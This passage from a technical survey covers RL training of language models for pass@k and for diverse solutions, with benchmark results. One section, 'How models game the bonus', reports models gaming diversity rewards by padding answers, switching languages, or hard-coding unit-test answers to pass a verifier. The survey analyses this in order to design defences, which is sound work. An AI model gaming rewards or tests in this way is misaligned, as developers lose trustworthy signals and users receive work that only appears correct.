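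Tang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a much larger model. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, with k = 8. Compared with ordinary training, pass@k training lowered pass@1 on the test problems from 26.2% to 20.6% but raised pass@100 from 39.8% to 51.8%. On the harder half of another benchmark, TACO, pass@1 fell only from 8.1% to 7.8%, while pass@100 rose from 11.8% to 18.0%. Gains from training at k = 8 can therefore extend to far larger numbers of attempts.

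Their results on mathematics were weaker. The 70B model could already solve about 90% of the MATH training problems within four attempts, so pass@k training had little to learn from, and ordinary training did just as well. During training, an 8B model trained for pass@4 scored only slightly higher on pass@4 than one trained the ordinary way, which also had quite a good pass@4 score on the test problems.

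The main test of MaxPO compared it with PKPO at k = 2, using Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, MaxPO's pass@256 was 2.4% higher than PKPO's for the Llama model and 5.2% higher for the Qwen model. GRPO remained competitive when the models had only a few attempts. Takashiro and colleagues also report that MaxPO's gradient variance was 77.4% lower than PKPO's on the Llama model at the end of training. They estimated this from the optimiser's running averages, because measuring the variance directly would have taken too much compute. In a small simulation where they could measure it directly, centring also reduced variance, and the reduction grew with the number of possible actions.

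Zhang and colleagues found that entropy stayed higher when k was larger, as did Walder and Karkhanis. In a maze task, Chen and colleagues found that the variety of wrong answers rose under pass@k training and stayed flat under pass@1 training. Neither measure shows whether the models kept several ways of solving the same prompt, and the gradient gives little reason to expect that they did, beyond the effect of stopping early.

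### Choosing k, the group size and a schedule

The simplest rule is to set k to the number of attempts the model will have in practice. In RSPO's tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training at k = 1 gave the best pass@1 on AIME 2024 and training at k = 8 gave the best pass@8, with a similar pattern on other benchmarks. For most values of k, Walder and Karkhanis also got the best results by training at that value or the nearest one they tried.

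A group has to be larger than k for the averaging to help. With n = k there is only one possible set, and the estimate of the weight is all or nothing. Zhang and colleagues, who recommend at least 2k rollouts, fixed k at 4 and tried groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32. The group of 4 did worst and the group of 32 did best. Group size can make a large difference. When Walder and Karkhanis ran the method of Tang and colleagues, which ties k to the group size, on ARC-AGI-1, Gemma2-9B found solutions to 22% of the training puzzles, against 84% for PKPO at k = 8. MaxPO can't run with n = k, because for each rollout it needs at least one set of k that excludes that rollout.

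Changing k can also change the effective learning rate. In Chen and colleagues' version, advantages shrink as k rises, so training at k = 8 was slower than at k = 4 until they raised the learning rate. A developer who compares values of k at one learning rate may be measuring the effect of step size instead of the effect of the objective.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids choosing a single k. Its method, MaxRL, averages the gradients of the accepted rollouts, whereas ordinary RL divides their sum by the group size. *RL2ML* (2026) explains that this works because the gradient of log p equals the sum, over every k, of the pass@k gradient divided by k. A group of n rollouts covers values of k up to n, or up to n − 1 when training subtracts the group mean, as *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves. Adding rollouts therefore changes the objective as well as reducing noise.

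With 16 rollouts and no baseline, MaxRL's weight is about 15 at a success rate of 1% and about 1.1 at 90%. It favours hard prompts roughly as much as pass@16 does but, unlike pass@16, still gives easy ones substantial weight. On a prompt that both the loop and the formula solve, the more common solution should therefore keep gaining probability, as it does in ordinary RL.

Developers can also lower k during training. Walder and Karkhanis trained at k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The final model matched an ordinarily trained model on pass@1 and beat it at every larger number of attempts they measured.

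Chen and colleagues saw a much larger benefit on Enigmata, a collection of logic and number puzzles. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a pass@1 of 12.9% after pass@1 training, 17.9% after pass@k training, and 30.8% when pass@1 training followed pass@k training. Much of the last gain came from cryptography puzzles, where pass@1 rose from 14.0% to 96.9% in the second phase. With the 32-billion-parameter model, pass@1 training alone already solved nearly all the cryptography puzzles, and the two-phase schedule raised overall pass@1 only from 45.2% to 46.8%. The schedule seems to help most when pass@1 training alone stops improving early.

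Switching to k = 1 reduces diversity because it restores the full weight on prompts that the model has nearly solved, where most of the drift between equally rewarded strategies happens. The final k = 1 phase should therefore be short, and developers should track how often the model uses each strategy during it.

### Why raising pass@k can lower pass@1

Training for pass@k can reduce pass@1, even though the two gradients point in the same direction on any single prompt. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) attributes this drop to conflicts between prompts. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, an update that helps with one can hurt another.

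Suppose a model solves each of nine easy prompts 80% of the time and one hard prompt 5% of the time. A small change to the parameters would raise the success rate by one point on each easy prompt and lower it by two points on the hard one. Pass@1 training makes this change, because the total gain is seven points. Pass@8 training weights a change in success rate by 0.0001 on each easy prompt and by 5.6 on the hard one, so it makes the opposite change. Average pass@8 then rises by about 1.1 points and average pass@1 falls by 0.7.

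Barakat and colleagues prove that the overall pass@k and pass@1 gradients conflict exactly when the weighted average of the prompts' agreement with the pass@1 gradient is negative. This can happen only if improving performance on some prompts would reduce average pass@1. If those prompts are harder than all the others, a large enough k always produces a conflict. If improving performance on the hard prompts mostly helps on the easy ones too, raising k is much safer.

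A test for conflicts in a real model used 464 MATH problems that an 8-billion-parameter model solved more than 85% of the time and 86 that it solved less than 10% of the time. Average agreement was positive when every problem counted equally and negative under the pass@k weights. Leaving out problems of middling difficulty makes a conflict easier to find, so the test shows that interference exists but not how common it is.

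Barakat and colleagues provide better evidence from training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for pass@8 on 2,000 MATH problems, a run they repeated five times. After 500 steps, pass@8 had risen from 83.8% to 85.5% and pass@1 had fallen from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine similarity between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients, which is negative when they conflict, fell from 0.03 at the start to −0.07 at step 125, when pass@1 had barely moved, and to −0.25 at the end. Without a matching run trained for pass@1, other aspects of the training can't be ruled out as a partial cause of the drop, but the timing fits their explanation that the gradients' conflict caused it.

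Before raising k, a developer can run the same check on a sample of hard prompts by computing their gradients and seeing whether they point against the average pass@1 gradient. If they do, a smaller k or a cap on the weights should limit the harm to pass@1. The average success rate can't replace this check, because two datasets with the same average can differ greatly in how much their gradients conflict.

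### When no attempt succeeds

The weight is largest on the hardest prompts, but it never exceeds k, and it multiplies a gradient that shrinks with the success rate. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a success. The other groups have no success to reinforce, so none of the methods described here gets a useful signal from them.

*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested pass@k training in this extreme case. It trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with different values of k on mathematics problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts. Raising k lowered the average reward, as one might expect, but also the share of problems solved within eight attempts, which is close to what the objective was meant to improve.

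They attribute this partly to the lack of successes. They also argue that pass@k moves reward towards failed responses, which narrows the gap between success and failure and makes it harder to learn from rare successes. Whether this happens depends on how the method scales its advantages. With one success in a group of eight, raising k from 1 to 4 widens the gap in PKPO's basic formula from 0.125 to 0.286. In Chen and colleagues' version, which divides by the standard deviation, the same change lowers the successful rollout's advantage from 2.65 to 1. For problems with very rare successes, leaving out that division or raising the learning rate is probably better.

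Qu and colleagues found that guidance did help. On half of the hard prompts, they gave the model the opening of a human-written solution and trained it to continue from there. The model then became better at the same problems without the opening. Mixing in easier problems made progress on the hard ones level off sooner.

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, concludes that pass@k is a diagnostic tool for exploration and not an objective. The gradient supports much of this position, because pass@k training can't reinforce a solution that the model never samples, and it doesn't make rarer solutions to a prompt more likely relative to common ones. A falling pass@k curve can still show that a model is losing solutions, even if training on pass@k is a poor way to recover them.

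The best counterevidence comes from ARC-AGI-1, where training Gemma2-9B at k = 8 raised its pass@1 from 2.0% to 26.7%. That made k = 8 the better objective even for someone who cared only about pass@1. Chen and colleagues' puzzle results also support this. These results are consistent with POPE's if the models sometimes solved the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and almost never solved POPE's problems. When successes are rare but do occur, giving them more weight can determine whether the model starts to improve.

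Pass@k is therefore a sensible objective when the model occasionally solves the prompts that matter and will have several attempts at them. It is a poor choice for keeping the model producing both the loop and the formula on a prompt that either can solve, because its reward doesn't depend on how the responses differ.

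## Adding a reward for being different

Responses can still become more alike under pass@k training. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that both the wording and the formulas in a model's rollouts became less varied during pass@k training on mathematics.

A diversity bonus gives each rollout a score for how much it differs from other responses, and training combines that score with the verifier's reward. The designer has to decide what counts as different, which responses to compare, how to combine the two scores, and whether failed responses can earn the bonus.

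### What counts as different

Final answers are the easiest thing to compare. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, chose them after finding that losing diversity on some problems can reduce it on others. They compared all the samples drawn during an RL run with the same number of samples from the base model. RL solved training problems faster at first but eventually solved fewer. It also tried fewer different answers than the base model on problems it had not yet solved. GRPO learns nothing directly from unsolved problems, so training on the solved ones probably caused this loss.

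The base model gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per problem on average, so a program can count them. But a bonus for unusual final answers can't protect the loop or the formula, because both return the same sum. The bonus helps on problems the model hasn't yet solved. With one such bonus, the average number of distinct answers in a group of eight rose from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved problems and stayed at 2.3 on solved ones.

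Rarity is another option, and it needs no comparison of content at all. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, pay more for responses that the model was unlikely to write. For an accepted response y, their method changes the advantage to:

advantage − γ × log(probability of y)

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so subtracting it raises the advantage, most of all for unlikely responses. The version they analyse uses the base model's probabilities and a KL penalty of strength β. Without the bonus, the best policy keeps the same probability ratio between any two accepted responses as the base model. The bonus changes a ratio of R to R^(1 − γ/β). For example, a response that was nine times as likely as another becomes three times as likely if γ is half of β, and equally likely if γ equals β. In practice, they use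 the probability under the policy that generated the rollouts because this made training more stable.

Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, pass@1 was 0.2 to 2.9 points higher than with GRPO, and pass@64 was 0.5 to 6.7 points higher. However, the bonus depends on exact wording, so a loop with odd variable names can earn more than a plainly written formula. Longer responses also tend to have lower probabilities, so the bonus as written favours length.

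Embeddings come closer to comparing meaning. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty et al., 2025) embeds every response in the group and puts the dot products of the embeddings into a matrix, L. The determinant of L is the squared volume that the embeddings span, which is close to zero when any two responses are near-copies. The paper's method, DQO, rewards log det(L + I), where adding the identity matrix I stops the logarithm from falling towards minus infinity. Each response's credit is how much this quantity would drop if that response were removed.

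The determinant has an advantage over average distance because a policy can maximise average distance with two clusters that lie far apart. In a test on travel recommendations, a model trained on average distance mostly suggested two major cities, while one trained on the determinant gave the widest range of suggestions. On GSM8K, DQO raised pass@10 from 87.9% to 91.2% and lowered pass@1 from 76.8% to 76.3%. An entropy bonus did slightly better on both, at 92.6% and 77.0%, but it worsened answers to general instructions, whereas DQO improved them.

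*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DARLING, a method that uses a classifier trained to decide whether two responses are equivalent. People labelled the training pairs for general prompts, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled those for mathematics. A response's diversity is the share of the other rollouts in its group that are not equivalent to it. If two of four jokes about programming rely on the same pun on "bug", each of those two scores 2/3 and the others score 1. Such a classifier could recognise the same loop under different variable names if its training pairs taught it to ignore names.

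For agents, which act over many steps, the sequence of actions can matter more than the text. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lets the developer choose which features of a rollout to describe, such as the locations an agent visits or its mix of actions. The method turns each rollout into a short list of numbers describing those features. In the simplest version, a rollout's bonus depends on its average distance from the other rollouts in the group.

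In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, rewarding varied locations raised the average distance between successful rollouts from 0.086 to 0.132 and lowered the success rate from 91.6% to 90.5%. When the task was to put a spray bottle in a cabinet, the ordinary agent took the same route in seven of eight attempts, while the agent trained with the bonus used three different routes.

The extra routes helped when the usual one stopped working. On tasks with a known alternative solution, Fu and colleagues told the agents to avoid certain locations, and the success rate was 85.4% with the bonus and 77.1% without it. When they made locations unavailable instead, the rates were 85.4% with the bonus and 77.9% without it. With no obstacles, the agent trained with the bonus did slightly worse, at 97.5% against 99.2%. These results are unusually direct evidence that spare strategies have practical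 value, because the experiments tested what happens when the usual strategy fails.

### The current group or the whole run

A response can be new to its group but familiar from earlier in training, or the reverse. Song and colleagues tried rewarding both kinds of novelty. Their history-based bonus for an answer is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that problem during the run. Simply adding this bonus helped the model solve more training problems but didn't reliably improve its test results. They suspected the bonus was sending the model back to answers it had already found to be wrong.

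Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better, because it penalized overused answers. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive when N is below 4 and negative when N is above 4. The bonus is switched off when every rollout in a group is correct, since it would otherwise penalize the model for repeating the right answer.

The group-based version ignores history and charges each rollout for the others that share its answer:

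bonus = −(number of other rollouts with the same answer) ÷ (group size)

Either bonus can fail to produce the intended variety. A policy could earn the history-based bonus by giving eight copies of its least-used answer, or the group-based bonus by giving the same eight different answers every time it sees the problem. Across four combinations of model and training set, the history-based bonus with a constant had the best final pass@1 in three, and the group-based bonus had the best final pass@32 in three. The two differed by at most about three points, with three runs per setting, so the choice between them probably matters less than using one at all. For Llama 3.1 8B trained on MATH, final pass@32 was 39.5% with GRPO, 41.7% with the history-based bonus and 42.6% with the group-based bonus.

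A small group also gives a poor estimate of how common a strategy is. A strategy that the model uses 30% of the time appears exactly once in about a fifth of groups of eight. In those groups, it earns the same bonus as a strategy that really is rare.

### Adding or multiplying

Suppose a group of eight contains six accepted loops (strategy A), one accepted formula (strategy B) and one failure unlike any of them. By DARLING's measure, each loop has a diversity of 2/7, because it differs from only two of the other seven. The formula and the failure each have a diversity of 1. The table shows the advantages after subtracting the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation.

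| Rollout | Reward alone | Bonus added, weight 0.5 | Bonus added, weight 2 | Reward × diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of six loops (A) | +0.125 | +0.036 | −0.232 | −0.054 |
| The formula (B) | +0.125 | +0.393 | +1.196 | +0.661 |
| The failure | −0.875 | −0.607 | +0.196 | −0.339 |

Adding the diversity bonus to the reward and multiplying the two both favour the formula over the loop. With addition, the result depends heavily on the bonus's weight. Above a weight of 1.4 the failure scores higher than each loop, and at a weight of 2 training makes the failure more likely. Multiplication has no weight to tune, and with pass/fail rewards it can't have this effect, because a failure's reward of zero stays zero whatever its diversity score.

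Multiplication has a drawback too, because it can discourage correct answers. Each loop in the example is correct but has a slightly negative advantage. If all seven accepted rollouts were loops, every advantage in the group would shrink to a seventh of its usual size, and the model would learn little from its successes. The effect is weaker on hard prompts. With two loops and six failures that differ from them, each loop keeps 6/7 of its reward. Multiplication therefore has the largest effect on prompts that the model usually solves, where the probabilities of equally rewarded strategies diverge fastest and pass@k training has almost no effect.

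The reward also has to be non-negative. If a reward model gives a poor response −2, multiplying by a diversity of 1 leaves the reward at −2, while multiplying by 0.5 raises it to −1. Multiplication would therefore favour the less original of two equally bad responses.

Li and colleagues compared adding the diversity reward to the quality reward with multiplying the two, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model that scored its answers to general prompts. Multiplying gave a win rate of 55.2% on AlpacaEval, where another model judges the answers, and 5.49 distinct answers per prompt on a separate test of novelty. Adding gave 53.2% and 5.23. They preferred multiplication mainly because it was simpler.

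The difference from GRPO was much larger. The model gave 5.28 distinct answers per prompt before training, and GRPO cut this to 2.08. GRPO's win rate was 48.7%, 6.4 points below DARLING's, but not all of that gap comes from the bonus, because DARLING also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Without the division, GRPO's win rate reached 52.6%, but its diversity rose only to 2.28 distinct answers. Adding the bonus while keeping the division gave 3.35, so the two changes work much better together.

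DARLING improved both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DARLING averaged 26.9% pass@1 and 61.0% pass@128 over four competition benchmarks, compared with 23.4% and 53.4% with GRPO. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains over GRPO were 1.9 and 10.2 points.

### Who can earn the bonus

A gated bonus goes only to responses that pass a correctness or quality test. Multiplying the bonus by a pass/fail reward does this automatically. If the bonus is added instead, the developer has to set it to zero for failures. In the example above, with a weight of 0.5, gating the added bonus puts each loop at +0.10, the formula at +0.46 and the failure at −1.04.

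Hu and colleagues tested how much the gate matters with their method, DIVER, which adds a bonus for using different word sequences from the rest of the group, or for using mathematical formulas that appear in no other response. They gave this bonus to accepted responses only, to failed responses only, to all responses, or to all responses with a penalty on length. Without the length penalty, rewarding failed responses, with or without accepted ones, made responses far longer and test accuracy much worse. Being wrong in a new way is easier than solving a hard problem, and a long response has more room to be unusual. The length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy stayed poor. Limiting the bonus to accepted responses was the only option that avoided both problems.

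With the gate, the best version of DIVER averaged 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.5% for Pass@k training and 40.7% for GRPO with a looser clipping rule.

Hu and colleagues also argue that their bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because they derive it from potential-based shaping, which guarantees this under certain conditions. Those conditions don't seem to hold here. By their own derivation, the bonuses for the individual steps add up to the diversity of the finished response, so the more unusual of two correct responses gets the higher total reward. The bonus therefore changes which policy is optimal, and without a gate it can favour an unusual mistake.

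The published location bonus for agents has no gate, which may explain some of the drop in success. When Fu and colleagues rewarded varied types of action instead of varied locations, the success rate fell from 91.6% to 86.8%.

Gai and colleagues go further than a gate and reverse the bonus for failures, so an unusual failure earns less reward than a common one. This pushes the model to vary its successes and concentrate its mistakes. Combining the bonus for unusual successes with the penalty for unusual failures worked better than using either alone.

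Their results also help to explain why studies disagree about entropy bonuses, which usually have no gate. On four tasks, they measured how an entropy bonus changed pass@8 and how many correct solutions a typical problem had:

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
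| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and there are often many ways to do so. Four tasks are too few to establish a threshold, and they differ in other respects. Still, a developer should check how many solutions the training problems have before rewarding variety across all responses.

### Setting the bonus to cancel the drift

The drift in the toy model, where a strategy's logit changes by its probability times its advantage, shows how large a gated bonus needs to be. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *G2RPO*, derive the same drift for GRPO and choose a bonus that can cancel it. They group the accepted rollouts into clusters by embedding and treat each cluster as a strategy. If there are K clusters and one of them holds a share y of the accepted rollouts, each rollout in it gets:

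bonus = λ × (1 ÷ (K × y) − 1)

This is zero for a strategy with an equal share, positive for a rarer one and negative for a more common one. Let s be the success rate and a the ordinary advantage of an accepted response. The strategy's probability is then s × y, and the change in its logit is:

s × y × (a + bonus) = s × (a − λ) × y + s × λ ÷ K

The last term is the same for every accepted strategy, so it doesn't affect the ratios between them. The remaining terms give the ordinary drift, with a − λ in place of a. The drift slows if λ is less than a and stops if they are equal. If λ is greater than a, the drift reverses and the strategies move towards equal shares.

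GRPO's normalisation makes a equal to √((1 − s)/s), which falls as the model improves. A constant bonus therefore becomes stronger relative to the drift late in training, when the drift does most of its damage. With λ at 1.5, the default in the experiments, the drift reverses once the success rate passes about 31%. This calculation leaves out the method's reduced advantage for failures, which Rad and colleagues include because spreading probability over more strategies slows the removal of mistakes.

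In the group of eight, GRPO's normalised advantage for every accepted rollout is +0.38. The bonus lowers each loop's advantage to −0.25 and raises the formula's to +4.13, so one lucky rollout can dominate an update. Rad and colleagues suggest capping the bonus as an optional safeguard, but their runs with 16 rollouts per prompt were stable.

They trained two models on mathematics and compared them with GRPO:

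| Model | Measure | Before RL | GRPO | G2RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Accepted clusters per prompt | 2.35 | 1.97 | 6.40 |
| | AIME 2024 | 52.1% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| | AIME 2025 | 38.7% | 46.7% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Accepted clusters per prompt | 3.36 | 1.45 | 10.25 |
| | AIME 2024 | 13.8% | 45.9% | 53.8% |
| | AIME 2025 | 9.2% | 37.5% | 40.3% |

The 14-billion-parameter model lost 57% of its accepted clusters under GRPO, and the 7-billion-parameter model lost 16%. The loss is more striking because more accurate models have more accepted responses to sort into clusters.

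The large gains with G2RPO are harder to interpret, because the same clustering procedure assigned the bonus and counted the strategies. Few competition problems have ten distinct solutions that a model would find in 16 attempts. The larger model's token entropy also rose from 0.87 before training to 1.90, so many of the extra clusters may differ only in wording. The AIME scores, which don't depend on the clustering, suggest that the added variety didn't reduce accuracy and may have improved it.

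### How models game the bonus

A correctness gate can't detect padding added after a correct answer. When Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a model with DQO on GSM8K and used the correctness of the answer as the only measure of quality, the model learned to give a correct answer and then add random or irrelevant text. The padding didn't lower the quality score, because the verifier checked only the answer, but it moved the embedding of the whole response away from the others.

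They responded by scoring GSM8K responses with a reward model instead of the answer check. They list the need for this change as a limitation of DQO, since much reasoning training relies on checking answers. A policy can learn to exploit a reward model too.

Li and colleagues saw similar behaviour with a bonus that already had a gate. Instead of using DARLING's classifier, they multiplied the correctness reward by the share of a response's four-word sequences that appeared in no other rollout. The model switched into other languages or added remarks about the problem's difficulty. It averaged 22.5% pass@1 on the competition benchmarks, compared with 23.4% for GRPO with no diversity bonus.

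DIVER also rewards unusual word sequences, but it has two defences besides the gate. It caps the bonus, so padding beyond a certain point earns nothing, and it reduces the weight of the bonus during training. The experiment on which responses could earn the bonus doesn't show how much either defence contributes. The declining weight may also leave little of the bonus late in training, when it is most needed.

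Song and colleagues block a different shortcut, in which a model could earn their bonus by attaching an odd final answer to its usual reasoning. They leave the answer's tokens out of the policy update, so the bonus can change how the model reasons but can't directly train it to write a strange answer.

An agent could earn the diversity bonus by wandering through irrelevant rooms. Fu and colleagues found no sign of this. At the highest bonus weight they tried, successful ALFWorld runs shortened from an average of 9.2 steps to 8.1.

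Developers can remove some of these opportunities by measuring diversity only on the part of a response that contains the strategy. This means cutting everything after the final answer in mathematics and stripping comments and unused functions from code. Padding can still appear inside the reasoning, so developers should also regularly read the responses that earn the largest bonuses. A classifier like DARLING's is harder to game with stray words, but the responses it rewards need the same checks, because models have learned to exploit the biases of a judge that scored their diversity.

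These defences can catch padding, but they can't separate legitimate solutions from exploits. The gate relies on the verifier, so a function that hard-codes the unit test answers passes the gate, and as long as that exploit is rare, it receives the largest bonus in the group.

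## Training on failures: negative-sample reinforcement

Negative-sample reinforcement penalises failed responses and leaves accepted ones out of training, whereas a diversity bonus rewards some accepted responses more than others. The theory is that a model that learns only what to avoid will keep more of its different ways of producing accepted responses.

Suppose the verifier gives +1 to a response it accepts and −1 to one it rejects. Then:

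expected reward = probability of an accepted response − probability of a rejected response

GRPO makes accepted responses more likely and rejected responses less likely. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained models with each kind of update alone. Positive-sample reinforcement updates the model only on accepted responses, and negative-sample reinforcement updates it only on rejected ones.

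### How one update moves the other tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, and every token in a response receives the response's reward. The token probabilities are a softmax of the logits, so differentiating the sampled token's log-probability gives the update:

- sampled token: change in logit = reward × (1 − its probability)
- any other token: change in logit = −reward × its probability

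Suppose the model is about to write the body of the summing function. It gives a probability of 0.6 to "total", which starts a loop, 0.3 to "return", which starts the formula, and 0.1 to "if", which starts a recursive solution. It samples "total", but the loop stops one number too early and fails the tests. With a learning rate of 1, the logit of "total" falls by 0.4, while the logits of "return" and "if" rise by 0.3 and 0.1. The table compares this with two other cases.

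| Case | "total" | "return" | "if" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.90 |
| Loop rejected | 0.438 | 0.441 | 0.120 | 0.98 |
| Loop accepted | 0.741 | 0.184 | 0.075 | 0.73 |
| Recursion rejected | 0.710 | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.69 |

The penalty favours the likeliest alternative more than a proportional split would. Zhu and colleagues describe it as moving probability to the other tokens in proportion to what they already have, but only the logit increases are proportional. Here the logit of "return" rises three times as much as that of "if", while its probability rises about seven times as much. With very small steps, the ratio of probability gains is 5.5 to 1, according to a formula derived in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026).

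When the verifier accepts the loop, both alternatives lose probability, even though "return" would also have led to a correct answer. Repeating this update makes the model start the same way nearly every time.

Penalties can narrow the policy too. If the model samples "if" and the recursion fails, "total" gains so much probability that "return" loses some, even though the logit of "return" rises. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes from it that negative feedback speeds up the policy's collapse, while Zhu and colleagues conclude that negative feedback preserves diversity. Which of them is right depends on the rejected token. According to YSS and colleagues, rejecting a token tends to raise entropy if its probability is above the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens, which is 0.46 in this example,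 and lowers entropy if its probability is below that sum.

### Why the two signs give different results

With unlimited rollouts, positive-only and negative-only training would make identical updates, because the probabilities of acceptance and rejection add up to one and raising the first is the same as lowering the second. In the toy model of the loop and the formula, negative-only training changes the logits by the same amounts on average as ordinary training, so the loop's probability rises relative to the formula's just as quickly.

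The differences seen in practice must come from training details such as small groups, repeated updates on the same rollouts and the optimiser. On a prompt the model always solves, positive-only training with a fixed reward keeps reinforcing whichever solutions happen to be in the group, so the policy can keep narrowing by chance. Negative-only training makes no update on that prompt.

*Don't Let Gains FADE* describes how Adam, the usual optimiser, can raise entropy without adding any strategies when failures carry more total weight than successes. With equal weight, their pushes on tokens that no rollout sampled cancel out, but extra weight on failures gives every unsampled token a tiny upward push. Adam rescales small gradients, so an absurd token can move as far as a sensible one. In the paper's experiments, higher entropy went with less varied output.

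### The original comparison

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, with eight rollouts per problem. They compared the two single-sign methods with GRPO and with PPO, the older method that GRPO simplified. They also tested Weighted-REINFORCE, or W-REINFORCE, which gives accepted responses a reward of +0.1 and rejected ones −1. These are the results on the MATH test problems, in per cent:

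| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 88.4 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 89.6 | 94.7 | 96.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 93.6 | 95.5 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 89.3 | 91.2 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| W-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 90.2 | 95.3 | 96.7 |

Negative-only training produced nearly all of GRPO's gain in pass@1 without reinforcing correct answers, and it did not reduce pass@256. Positive-only training scored below the base model by pass@8. Entropy on the test problems stayed close to the base model's under negative-only training, while it dropped quickly under positive-only training and more gradually under PPO and GRPO.

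On AIME 2025, pass@256 was 56.7% with W-REINFORCE, 53.3% with negative-only training and 50.0% with GRPO. The benchmark has only 30 problems, so each method is one problem ahead of the next.

The comparison with GRPO isn't quite fair because the GRPO and PPO runs had a small KL penalty and the single-sign runs had none. In the experiment by Yue and colleagues, such a penalty made pass@128 much lower, so it could explain part of GRPO's deficit at large k. The penalty can't explain the gap between positive-only and negative-only training, since neither used one.

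On a second model, Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode switched off, negative-only training showed no clear advantage over GRPO. It reached 94.0% pass@1 and 98.0% pass@64 on MATH, compared with 93.9% and 98.2% for GRPO. Positive-only training did not improve the model.

Zhu and colleagues also report that negative-only training made the model worse after several hundred updates. W-REINFORCE did not have this problem, which suggests that even a small reward for success helps keep training stable.

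### Tests on other models

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan et al., 2025) repeated the experiment of training on only positive or only negative samples, using three models and DAPO as the standard method. On Qwen2.5-7B-Math, negative-only training only matched DAPO's pass@32. On a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, using either kind of sample alone hurt performance.

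The third model, Qwen3-8B-Base, failed under both positive-only and negative-only training. With positive-only training, it learned to guess answers without reasoning. With negative-only training, its reward fluctuated without steady progress, and it eventually produced garbled text. Tang, Zhan and colleagues also counted how many of a model's word sequences had never appeared earlier in training, and negative-only training produced the most. They interpret this as the discovery of new reasoning, but garbled text would also score high on that measure.

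W-REINFORCE has also had mixed results. The table shows average single-attempt accuracy, in per cent, from two later comparisons. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5 and Llama models, and *ResRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.

| Model and test | Before RL | GRPO | W-REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 25.8 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
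| Llama3.2-3B, mathematics | 14.2 | 23.3 | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 33.1 | 35.9 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 42.9 | 53.1 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 45.1 | 56.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic puzzles | 3.1 | 34.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH reasoning tasks | 42.4 | 54.4 | 15.4 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, W-REINFORCE also raised pass@256 to 80.2%, compared with 76.1% for GRPO. For the Llama model, it was slightly worse than GRPO on both measures.

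The last two rows come from one failed run, in which Peng and colleagues trained the model on logic puzzles. The model solved only 3.1% of them at the start, so nearly every rollout failed. At that success rate, W-REINFORCE puts about 300 times as much total weight on failures as on successes. Penalties can help a model that already has good alternatives, but here they mostly moved probability from one wrong answer to another. The method didn't preserve diversity either, as pass@128 fell from 28.7% to 3.9%.

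Positive-only training has also done better than Zhu and colleagues' results suggest. YSS and colleagues tested a version called WAPO on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, using mathematics and questions that require several searches. WAPO matched or beat GRPO and DAPO in accuracy and pass@k, and its advantage was clearest where the other methods collapsed. In a separate test, one of the models learned quickly under negative-only training and then collapsed.

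The two versions of positive-only training treat easy prompts differently. Zhu and colleagues gave every accepted response the same reward, regardless of how often the model already solved the problem. With pass/fail rewards, WAPO's update is proportional to the failure rate, so it is zero when every rollout succeeds. Much of the narrowing in the original experiment may therefore have come from continuing to reward solved problems rather than from rewarding success itself.

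### Open-ended questions

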